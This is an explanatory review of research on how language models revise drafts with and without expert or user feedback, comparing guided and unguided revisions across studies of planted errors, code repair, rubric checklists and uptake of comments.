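# Expert feedback in language-model revision: does it constrain or improve the result?

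## What is compared when a model revises with and without expert feedback?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can revise text as well as write it. People ask for a clearer email, a stronger essay, or a fix to code the model has just written. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of some 159,000 user queries in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, asked for a revision. Some users explain what is wrong, while others ask only for something better. When the person explaining is an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, comparing a revision made with their feedback to one made without it shows what the feedback changed.

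### The loop and its notation

A model M answers a prompt, q, with a draft, r. Someone with relevant knowledge or skill then comments on the draft. This comment is called expert feedback, f, or a "critique". The model uses the prompt, draft and feedback to produce a guided revision, M(q, r, f). To find out what f contributed, a researcher compares this with an unguided revision, M(q, r), which the same model produces from the same prompt and draft with only a general request to improve the text.

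*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses two nearly identical instructions for revising a draft, one with feedback and one without. Both tell the model to better serve the user's intent, avoid any hint that the text is a revision, and write a short analysis before the rewrite. The guided version adds a block containing the feedback and a few words pointing to it. The unguided version still tells the model to look for gaps, inaccuracies and shifts of tone in the draft, but it includes no outside criticism.

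When a model repeats the unguided step over several rounds, often writing its own critique each time, the process is self-refinement. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of such methods, distinguish three stages: initial response, feedback and refinement. They call the variant that skips the middle stage direct refinement. (Anthropic's Constitutional AI work tested whether models need that middle stage at all.)

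### Why the draft is the wrong baseline

A second pass changes the text even when nobody has commented on it, so comparing a guided revision with the draft does not isolate the expert's contribution. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) compared both guided and unguided revisions with the draft. An early OpenAI model summarised Reddit posts, annotators hired for the study described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and the model revised with or without that comment. Human evaluators preferred the guided revision to the draft 63.9% of the time and the unguided revision to the draft 59.4% of the time.

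If Q is rated quality, the apparent gain splits in two:

Q(M(q, r, f)) − Q(r) = [Q(M(q, r)) − Q(r)] + [Q(M(q, r, f)) − Q(M(q, r))]

The gain from guided revision has two parts. The first comes from making a second pass, which takes no expert time, and only the second comes from the feedback. Win rates don't add exactly, but on these figures about two-thirds of the guided revision's advantage over even odds would have come without the feedback. The remaining 4.5 points are a modest result, given a standard error of about 2 points on each figure.

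Feedback had a clearer effect on whether revisions fixed the main fault. Crowd workers judged that revisions addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time when the model was given the annotator's comment, and 30.8% of the time when it wasn't.

A model can also damage a text when it revises without feedback. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments, compared ten texts per dataset by hand with versions "improved" by Meta's Llama 3.1. When the original cited references, the model sometimes added others that did not exist, even though it had received no critique. If it had received one, someone comparing the revision only with the draft might have blamed the critique for the invented references.

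The draft is still a workable baseline for ranking critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a method that rewards a critique-writing model according to how the revision compares with the initial response. Any improvement the model would have made by revising without a critique is roughly the same for all critiques of the same draft, so it has little effect on their ranking, but it does affect whether a critique appears to help at all.

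Whether an unguided revision is a fair comparison depends largely on how the general request is worded. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), models repairing nearly correct code rewrote more than the repair needed, and an explicit instruction to preserve the original helped. An expert's comment may therefore restrain a model no more than a one-sentence instruction would have. Effort matters too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares revisions made with and without a critique, and also includes the best of eight answers written from scratch. Kamoi and colleagues warn that if the model could have written a better first draft with the information it already had, almost any revision will look like a success.

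### Where the comparison comes from

Early work used people to filter a model's edits. In *Read, Revise, Repeat*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2022) built R3, a system in which a small model proposed edits to a document and a human accepted or rejected each one. The accepted edits went into the next round, for up to three rounds. Three people with linguistics degrees did the filtering. On ten scientific texts, the filtered process made 148 edits, against 175 when the system accepted all its own suggestions. Three other annotators, computer science graduates, compared the final texts with human-revised versions and scored their quality from 0 to 1. The filtered texts averaged 0.68 and the unfiltered texts 0.28. The sample is tiny and the model long obsolete, but the design is still instructive because the linguists could contribute only by rejecting edits, not by adding words of their own.

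In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote feedback on 100 model summaries, sampled 20 revisions of each using that feedback, and kept the revision most similar to it. Human evaluators found at least one of the feedback's points in 72% of the chosen revisions, compared with 15% of revisions made without feedback. The researchers wanted training data and went on to train a model on the revisions. The 2023 study expanded this to 5,000 samples, with feedback from hired annotators instead of the researchers.

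Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, then removed the human. One model wrote the draft, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, scored by automatic measures, human preference and GPT-4, the average gain over the draft was about 20 percentage points. In mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that an answer was wrong, which is roughly the role an expert might play.

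### What feedback looks like, and who gives it

Expert feedback varies in how much detail it gives. An expert may only flag that something is wrong, mark where the problem is without describing it, describe the fault, or provide the fix. A rubric lists what a good text must contain, but may leave the model to work out where the draft falls short. In direct editing, the expert changes the text, leaving the model nothing to interpret.

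Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared three of these forms on the same kind of fault. They had a model insert one error into each of a set of sound answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. The model also wrote mock user feedback at three strengths. A stronger model judged whether the revision had fixed the error.

| Feedback in the prompt | Errors repaired, smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | Errors repaired, larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) |
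|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| "You are wrong" | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| Description of the fault | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| Instruction for the fix | 80.8% | 95.6% |

Even the bare flag helped, although it contains nothing about the subject. Madaan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model critiqued its own output. On reversing a review's sentiment, specific feedback scored 43.2, generic feedback 31.2, and no feedback 0. On code optimisation, the three conditions scored within 3 points of each other, so the value of specific comments depends heavily on the task.

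A rubric can also raise scores a great deal. Lee and colleagues tested models on 1,000 problems, from mathematics to bar-exam essays, each with a checklist of about ten items. After five rounds of unguided revision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the whole checklist on 31.3% of problems. When it was shown the checklist but not told how to meet it, the figure was 75.8%. However, another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers against that same checklist, so Gemini had already seen the grading criteria when it revised.

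The source of feedback matters as much as its form. Strictly, evidence about expert feedback requires a person with relevant knowledge or skill whose comments on a draft go to the model. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come close in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They gave three models the comments that human experts had written in 2021 on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. This falls short only because students wrote the drafts. Feedback from hired annotators is further from the strict definition, though summarising a Reddit post requires little specialist knowledge.

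Ordinary users know what they wanted, but not necessarily whether the answer is right. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, a model classified only 47.9% of users' critical comments as relevant to anyone else asking the same question. The rest reflected personal taste or circumstance, such as wanting the pasta recipe to be vegan. By contrast, simulated comments are nearly always correct and relevant, because the model that writes them has just inserted the error. They can show whether a model acts on good advice, but not whether a busy expert would have spotted the error.

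| Study | Who gave the feedback | Text under revision | Who judged | Expert feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three linguists, accepting or rejecting edits | Human-written documents | Three computer science graduates | Experts, but no comments |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | The researchers | Model summaries | Human evaluators | Nearly |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Hired annotators | Model summaries | Human evaluators | Nearly |
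| Madaan and colleagues | The model itself | Model outputs on seven tasks | Automatic scores, people, GPT-4 | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Checklist items | Model answers | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Human writing experts | Student essays | Text statistics, for the most part | Yes, on human drafts |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Simulated and real users | Model answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |

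The studies in the "No" rows are still relevant because they show what models do with comments in general, and expert feedback is one kind of comment.

### Two hypotheses and four outcomes

Expert feedback might improve a revision by adding knowledge that the model lacks or fails to apply. It might also constrain the revision by narrowing the model's attention to the points in the critique. If feedback adds knowledge, M(q, r, f) should repair more of the faults that the critique mentions than M(q, r) does. If it narrows attention, M(q, r, f) should change less of the text that the critique doesn't discuss and repair fewer of the faults that the critique omits.

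The two predictions are compatible. They concern different parts of the same text, and a single critique could easily have both effects. The two mechanisms also overlap. Telling a model "you are wrong" gives it no legal or medical knowledge, but it may make the model search harder and find the error.

Lee and colleagues gave models half of each checklist and withheld the rest. The models acted accurately on the half they received but continued to struggle with the other half. This supports the first hypothesis but only suggests the second, because the same models also hardly improved when they revised without guidance. To show narrowing, a study would have to find that models handle unlisted faults worse with guidance than without it. Abdulhai and colleagues provide better support for the second hypothesis. They found that models shifted the emotional language of the student essays even more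 when they revised without the experts' comments.

Four outcomes are needed to keep the hypotheses apart:

- Faults fixed. The issue resolution rate is the share of known faults in the drafts that a revision repairs. Uptake is the share of feedback items that it carries out. The two come apart when the feedback is mistaken.
- Amount changed. This covers edit scope (whether a change touches a word, a phrase, a sentence or more) and meaning drift, a change in what the text claims that nobody asked for.
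- Length and hedging. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or qualifies a claim, such as "may" or "in some cases".
- Rated quality, as judged by people or by an AI judge, a language model that scores texts or picks the better of two and has biases of its own.

Even the first of these is hard to measure with real user feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their automatic verdicts against those of human annotators, agreement was high for planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only 0.24 for real user feedback.

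### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a twenty-year-old who was hurt in a car crash in England at fifteen asks a model how long they have to bring a claim. The model's draft is four sentences long and has one error, in the second sentence. A personal injury solicitor reads it and writes, "Wrong birthday: in England the three years run from the eighteenth. Sixteen is the Scottish rule."

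| Draft | Guided revision | Unguided revision |
|---|---|---|
| In England you normally have three years to start a personal injury claim in court. | Unchanged | In England a personal injury claim is generally subject to a three-year time limit. |
| Because you were a child when the crash happened, the three years run from your sixteenth birthday. | Because you were a child when the crash happened, the three years run from your eighteenth birthday, so you have until you turn twenty-one. | Because you were a child when the crash happened, this period will usually run from your sixteenth birthday, although exceptions may apply. |
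| Telling the other driver's insurer about the claim does not stop the clock. | Unchanged | Telling the other driver's insurer about the claim may not stop the clock, so it is important to act promptly. |
| A solicitor can help you gather the evidence. | Unchanged | A solicitor can advise you on your circumstances and help you gather evidence such as medical records and witness statements. |

The guided revision fixes the draft's one known fault and changes only one sentence. The unguided revision changes all four sentences without fixing the fault. The draft has 53 words, the guided revision 60 and the unguided revision 76. The draft and the guided revision each have one hedge ("normally"), while the unguided revision has four. One of the new hedges also causes meaning drift. It replaces "does not stop the clock", which was true and useful, with "may not", which could lead readers to hope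 that the clock will stop.

Quality ratings depend on who gives them. The solicitor would reject the unguided version because it tells someone who can still bring a claim that the deadline passed a year ago. A reader who doesn't know the rule might well prefer that version, because it is fuller, sounds more careful and gives practical advice about medical records. That reader would have a point about the records, since the solicitor's two lines of feedback didn't mention evidence and the guided revision left the sentence about it as thin as before.

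## Does feedback fix errors the model would miss on its own?

Feedback fixes errors the model would miss on its own, provided it comes from outside the model. The size of the gain is much less settled, ranging from about 3 percentage points to more than 75 in published comparisons. It depends on how many errors the model would have fixed without feedback and how much of the solution the feedback reveals.

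### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started with 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, a public collection of programming, mathematics and logic questions, and with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed to be sound. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then spoiled every answer in four ways, changing as little as possible each time. That made 2,000 drafts with one known error apiece:

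- Causality inversion swaps a cause with its effect. High inflation no longer forces the central bank to raise interest rates; the rate rise forces the inflation.
- Crucial omission deletes a detail that the answer needs. A database command for removing inactive users loses its condition, and so removes everyone.
- Entity swap replaces a name or number with a plausible wrong one, such as one software library for another.
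- Logic reversal flips a condition, so that a program installs only if the user is not an administrator.

Human annotators checked 64 of the spoiled answers and judged 92.2% of them clearly wrong. Spoiling worked less often on creative writing, where only 59.4% of a sample of 32 answers were wrong afterwards, so the researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

On these drafts, as the earlier table showed, a comment that explained the fix raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 49.2% to 80.8%. Gemini's gain varied little by type of error and was between 7.0 and 10.6 points for all four types. Qwen gained least on reversed causes (26.3 points) and most on swapped entities (35.7 points).

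Don-Yehiya and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the small model, Qwen. The text of their paper gives 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, while the tables give 80.8% and 49.2%. The table figures are safer because they match the average of the rates for the four error types. But neither pair fits the researchers' count of 574 drafts that Qwen fixed only with feedback. Even the smaller gain, 31.6 points in the tables, would require at least 632 such drafts out of 2,000. Perhaps Qwen produced usable revisions for only some of the drafts.

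Gemini's figures are consistent. It fixed 205 drafts only with feedback, and its net gain of 9.3 points equals 186 drafts, so it fixed about 19 only without feedback. A comment explaining a fault therefore very rarely interfered with its repair.

For the real cases, the researchers searched a public collection of chatbot conversations for users objecting to an answer. Some users repeated the request or corrected the mistake, while others said only that the answer was wrong or asked whether the model was sure. Filtering out matters of taste left 1,000 cases. Gemini resolved 70% of them without the user's comment and 89% with it. Qwen resolved 26% without the comment and 53% with it.

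These results are more interesting because real people wrote the complaints about mistakes that nobody had planted, but they are also less reliable. The AI judge checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, not whether it was correct, so a revision that followed a mistaken user still counted as a success. If the user had said only "that's incorrect", the judge had little to go on. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators only slightly better than chance (the kappa of 0.24 mentioned earlier, on 63 cases). The guided model had also read the same complaint that the judge used to grade its revision.

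That last advantage can't explain the whole effect. For the planted errors, the judge always worked from the full instruction for the fix, yet feedback helped even when the model had seen only a vaguer comment.

Gemini 3 Flash both planted the errors and, in separate calls, repaired them. It may well find errors it invented easy to spot, in which case 86.3% overstates what it can do unaided. The drop to 70% on real complaints is consistent with this, although the real cases differ in many other ways.

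### Finding the fault and knowing the cure

To repair a fault without help, a model has to notice it and then correct it. Let d be the chance that it notices the fault, and c the chance that it corrects a fault it has noticed. Then:

Fixed without feedback = d × c

Fixed after a comment that describes the fault = c

Gain from the comment = c × (1 − d)

On this simple account, feedback helps most when the model could easily correct a fault but doesn't notice it. A comment that supplies the correction also raises c.

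Don-Yehiya and colleagues' graded comments allow a rough estimate of how many errors each model detects on its own. When the comment described the fault without giving the correction, Qwen fixed 65.9% of errors and Gemini 92.8%. Dividing the unguided rates by these figures suggests that Qwen detected about 75% of the errors on its own and Gemini about 93%. Gemini could therefore correct nearly every error it detected. Almost half of Qwen's total gain, 14.9 points out of 31.6, came only when the comment contained the correction, which means that Qwen often lacked the knowledge to fix an error and had not simply missed it.

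The estimates are loose because the researchers tried the weaker comments on only 100 questions for each type of error. On what appears to be that smaller set, Gemini succeeded 81.7% of the time without guidance. Describing the fault added 9.2 points, and saying only that something was wrong added 3.2. For reversed causes, saying only that something was wrong lowered Gemini's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. With so few drafts, that drop could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a model told that something is wrong, but not what, may change a part that was right.

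The model often still missed these errors when it revised again without feedback. For drafts that Gemini had fixed only with feedback, the researchers had it revise its failed unguided revisions a second time, both with and without the comment. In 123 cases, it fixed the error with the comment but not without it. Gemini also had more trouble recognising a correct repair by Qwen when Gemini itself had needed feedback to fix the error.

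The best evidence from actual experts comes from programming. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong, with two people commenting on each program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs for each comment, and 25 more for each of two critiques it had written itself. A repair succeeded only if it passed all the tests, so nobody had to judge the results.

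| Difficulty of the task | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's own critique | Repairs that passed, programmer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programmers' feedback worked better than GPT-4's, and it was more often right. Olausson and colleagues read all the comments and found 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also proposed large changes of approach slightly more often, and in 7 comments they admitted that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Their advantage did not come from writing the code themselves, since only 2 of their comments contained more than one line of code.

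The experiment did not test revision without any critique. It shows that an expert's comment works better than the model's own, but a bad self-critique could in principle leave a model worse off than none. Each programmer had about an hour to write roughly five comments, but the researchers did not track how long they took.

Anthropic's researchers had found self-critique unreliable about six months earlier, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model revised its own harmful answers, sometimes after writing a critique and sometimes directly, and a second model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored the results. Writing a critique first improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. In a sample the researchers read from their 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were usually less harmful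 than the originals. Presumably the general instruction to remove harm produced most of the improvement, and the large model didn't need its own critique to follow it. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

These experiments helped shift attention from self-critique to the source of the criticism. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) summarises a survey by Kamoi and colleagues as concluding that self-correction works best with credible outside feedback or with training specifically for correction.

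### When the marking scheme becomes the feedback

Lee and colleagues found by far the largest gains from feedback. Their problems cover 11 domains and come from South Korean university entrance essays, the California bar exam, Stanford statistics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Models used reference answers to draft most of the checklists of yes-or-no questions, which the researchers then edited. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

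Each model wrote a first answer and could then revise it four times. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 marked every item as met.

| Model | First answer | Fifth version, unguided | Fifth version, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
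| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points, and many scored lower. With guidance, scores rose sharply. Ten of the sixteen proprietary models finished above 90%, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model that did. The researchers make the gains sound more uniform when they write that most proprietary models and most large open ones finished above 90%.

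The all-or-nothing score misses some unguided progress. GPT-5 raised the share of individual items it satisfied from 53.4% to 58.6%, while its pass rate barely moved. Models also made some unguided progress in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Elsewhere, the models mostly stopped looking for errors. The unguided prompt allowed them to declare the answer finished, and on average they did so around the third or fourth version. DeepSeek-R1 cut the length of its reasoning by 69.7% after the first answer, and in one published example it decided that a solution needed no substantive changes. In Madaan and colleagues' earlier tests, ChatGPT also readily accepted its own mathematics.

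The guided models' feedback came directly from the checklist used to grade them. After each version, a simple rule turned every failed checklist question into a requirement, so that "Does the response accurately...?" became "The response should accurately...". Each round of feedback therefore gave the model the grading criteria it still hadn't met, which an expert reading the draft without the checklist could not do.

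Lee and colleagues' published examples allow a partial test of whether this feedback reveals the answer. In eight of these examples, drawn from the sciences, engineering, mathematics and chess, only one checklist states the final answer. That checklist is for an ecology question about which three of eight groupings are correct, and one item lists them as 1, 4 and 8. A model that fails this item can copy the answer from the feedback.

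The other checklists give subtler hints. One problem asks for the probability that a marble, jumping at random along a row of bins, escapes through a portal before a torch melts it. Its checklist doesn't give the answer, 3/10, but it does say that the solution should recognise that the escape probability is linear or constant away from the portal and torch, which is the main insight needed to solve the problem. At the opposite extreme, the checklist for a question about who played White in a certain chess game checks only whether the response names the right player, so a model that fails that item learns only that it should try another name.

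The objection is about half right, because the feedback rarely contains the final answer but often explains how to reach it. An expert's comment may do that too, and there is nothing improper about it, but it makes the result a poor measure of how well models respond when a fault is only pointed out.

The experiment that showed models the whole checklist, without telling them which items they had failed, helps separate the two explanations. The models could stop early, as in ordinary unguided revision, so persistence can't explain the difference between the two sets of results.

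| Model and version | Whole checklist, no verdicts | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second version | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth version | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, second version | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fifth version | 48.2% | 69.7% |

At the first revision, telling the models which checklist items had failed improved Gemini's results only a little and Llama's not at all. Nearly all of the early gain came from the content of the checklist. Knowing which items had failed helped later, as the models returned to those they still hadn't satisfied.

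Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because an item like the one about the marble shows a model both what is missing and how to supply it. Such an item raises both d and c, as defined above. To isolate detection, someone would have to point out the weak step in the solution without saying what belonged there.

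Errors in the marking are a further problem. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90% of individual items, but each problem has about ten items. If its mistakes were independent, it would mark every item correctly on only about 35% of problems. The guided models could also keep revising until GPT-4.1 passed their answers, even if it did so by mistake. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.4% therefore means that GPT-4.1 eventually passed nearly all its answers. It is unknown how often a human examiner would have passed them.

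### Do stronger models need less help?

Feedback raised the share of planted errors fixed by 9.3 points for Gemini and 31.6 points for Qwen. Gemini had far fewer errors left to fix, so this difference doesn't by itself show that feedback matters less as models improve and catch more of their own mistakes. It makes sense to compare the share of leftover errors that feedback removed, which is the gain divided by the percentage of errors that remained after unguided revision.

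| Model and cases | Unguided | Guided | Gain in points | Share of leftover faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, planted errors | 48.5% | 54.7% | 6.2 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

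By this measure, Gemini used feedback at least as well as Qwen on the planted errors and much better on the real complaints. It gained fewer points only because it started higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 400 drafts. It started almost level with Qwen but gained a fifth as much, so a model's starting score alone doesn't predict how much it will gain from feedback.

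On Lee and colleagues' harder problems, the weakest models gained least. Over the five versions, guidance added 1.8 points for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 28.7 for the eight-billion model and 65.0 for the seventy-billion model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a capable model with a poor first score, gained the most, at 84.9 points. GPT-5, which started much higher, gained 51.6.

GPT-5's result may partly be an artefact of the experiment's 10,000-token limit. Its first answers passed outright nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but satisfied far fewer items overall (53.4% against 72.5%). This suggests that some answers failed almost every item, which would happen if GPT-5 reached the limit before finishing them.

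In the programming study, feedback also helped most on tasks of middle difficulty. With GPT-4 held fixed, the programmers' comments added 20 points on introductory tasks, 26 on interview-level tasks and 11 on competition tasks. The model fixes much of what is wrong by itself on easy tasks, while on very hard ones even a good explanation often isn't enough.

The gain from feedback shrinks as models improve, but only once they are good enough to use the feedback, and only on a fixed set of tasks. The gain may well return if stronger models work on harder tasks.

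It is unclear how much feedback still helps the best models of 2026. The most recent model with a published comparison of this kind is Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model that is noticeably less capable than the best ones. The models in Lee and colleagues' study all date from 2025 or earlier. On everyday questions with a single planted mistake, the strongest current models probably leave little for a comment to fix. We can't assume the same for questions those models answer with low confidence, which are the ones people would consult an expert about.

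### Correcting the draft or solving the problem again?

A reviser may produce a successful revision without correcting the draft, by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch. Ning and colleagues tested this in systems where one model revises another's work. These systems used no human feedback, but the method exposes the same ambiguity in studies that do.

They compared four scores: the first model's draft (x₁), the second model's revision of that draft (x₂), the second model's own answer without seeing any draft (x₃), and its revision of an empty placeholder in the format of a draft (x₄). The total gain then splits into parts:

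x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The term x₃ − x₁ is the gain from having a different model solve the problem from scratch. The term x₄ − x₃, which the researchers call the scaffold effect, comes from being given a revision task and something in the form of a draft to work on. The remainder, x₂ − x₄, is the value of the draft's actual content.

In the pairing below, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revised them.

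| Test | Draft (x₁) | Revision (x₂) | Gemini alone (x₃) | Placeholder (x₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science, multiple choice | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, competitive programming | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% |

On the science questions, Gemini's revisions of GPT-4o-mini's drafts scored 54 points higher than the drafts themselves, but Gemini did slightly better without a draft. The small difference between its revisions of real drafts and of placeholders was within the range of chance, so there is no sign that it got anything useful from the drafts.

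On programming problems, Gemini did much better with a draft than without one, but better still with an empty shell of a program. It scored 7.9 points lower with the real draft than with the shell. In a second pairing, with GPT-5-mini as reviser, the gap was 3.1 points overall and grew from 0.6 on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that a bad program anchors the reviser, which patches the program's structure when it should start again.

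The scaffold effect may come from the empty shell, an instruction to check the code, or both, because the experiment introduced them together. When Gemini worked alone, its prompt requested only a solution, while the revision prompt included an instruction to review the code carefully and identify errors.

Drafts helped more when the roles were reversed and the weaker model revised the stronger one's answers. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone and 57.6% when it revised Gemini's answers. But Gemini's answers were 89.9% correct before the revision, so GPT-4o-mini's changes lowered accuracy by 32.3 percentage points.

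This complicates the results on planted errors, where o3 wrote the drafts and other models revised them. When Gemini fixed an error without feedback, it may have spotted the mistake, or it may have solved the question itself and overwritten the faulty line. If it did the latter, the errors it fixed only with feedback would tend to be on questions it couldn't solve alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not have Gemini answer the questions from scratch, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

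A study of expert feedback could also use the placeholder, giving the model a comment that has the form of a critique but no substance. The bare "you are wrong" comes close to this. In the headline figures, it produced 3.4 points of Gemini's 9.3-point gain and 10.3 of Qwen's 31.6, about a third in each case. That third depended on the drafts being wrong, as nearly all of them were. An expert who has read a draft can usually tell whether it is wrong, whereas an automatic "look again" is attached to every answer, including correct ones.

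## Why do models carry out some comments and not others?

Correct feedback raises scores only when the model acts on it. A revision can have perfect uptake, carrying out every item of feedback, and still ruin something else, so uptake needs a companion measure:

Preservation = parts that were right and stayed right ÷ parts that were right

Suppose a report has twenty paragraphs, and an expert finds one fault in each of four. A revision that fixes three of the faults but spoils two sound paragraphs has an uptake of 75% and preserves 87.5% of the sound paragraphs. The number of faulty paragraphs only falls from four to three.

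### Four ways a comment fails

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. Their records and an older collection of researchers' requests contain examples of four different failures:

- The model ignores the comment. Qwen3 Coder Flash, a programming model, resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.
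- The model carries out half of it. In one of the exchanges that Xu, Lo and colleagues collected for *KIWI* (2024), a researcher asked for a definition as the first sentence of an answer. The model added the definition but put it somewhere else.
- The model acknowledges the comment without making the change. In one programming task, the tests called a function that the instructions had never named, and the feedback showed the missing name. On its fourth attempt Qwen3 Coder Flash noted the mismatch, put it down to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed.
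- The model carries out the comment but breaks something that was right. This happened mostly on tasks with many separate requirements, where a revision could meet every request in the feedback and still fail.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. It labelled 22% as meeting none of the requests in the feedback, 34% as meeting at least one fully or in part, and 44% as meeting all of them. A second model labelled a sample, and its labels matched 80% of the time. These rates probably understate how well models handle a first comment, because a run that fails five times adds four revisions to the count, while a run that succeeds on the second attempt adds only one. The feedback came from test results, rubric verdicts and another model's questions, not from human experts.

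Longer documents show a similar pattern. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models received feedback and scores on whole projects, which they could revise twice. In 35 of 294 revision rounds, the model changed no files. Models edited a relevant file for 76% of the rubric items that had lost marks. The item's score then rose in 47% of cases, fell in 6%, and stayed the same in 47%.

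### When the feedback is complete and correct

A vague or mistaken comment can explain poor uptake. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that explanation. A fixed set of rules checked each draft and listed every remaining violation, and the same rules decided whether the revision had succeeded. Any failure therefore lay in the model's response. Nineteen models revised their own drafts up to eight times, on 480 tasks in each of three families:

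- Exact-length tasks set a word count and a few words or phrases that had to stay in the text. The feedback gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any required words that were missing.
- Lexical tasks required particular words to appear, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional tasks set a number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

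Each lexical and compositional task came with a human-written text that met all its rules, so all of them were possible. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which a model's first draft met every rule, and the percentage after up to eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
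| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

Across all 19 models, final success averaged 42.2% on exact-length tasks, 47.3% on lexical tasks and 77.1% on compositional tasks. The paper's title suits the weaker models better than the strongest ones, which nearly always succeeded in the end. But even the strongest models seldom succeeded at once, and few experts would send the same correction eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, missed the exact length in about 95% of its first drafts, and its first revision corrected fewer than 30% of those.

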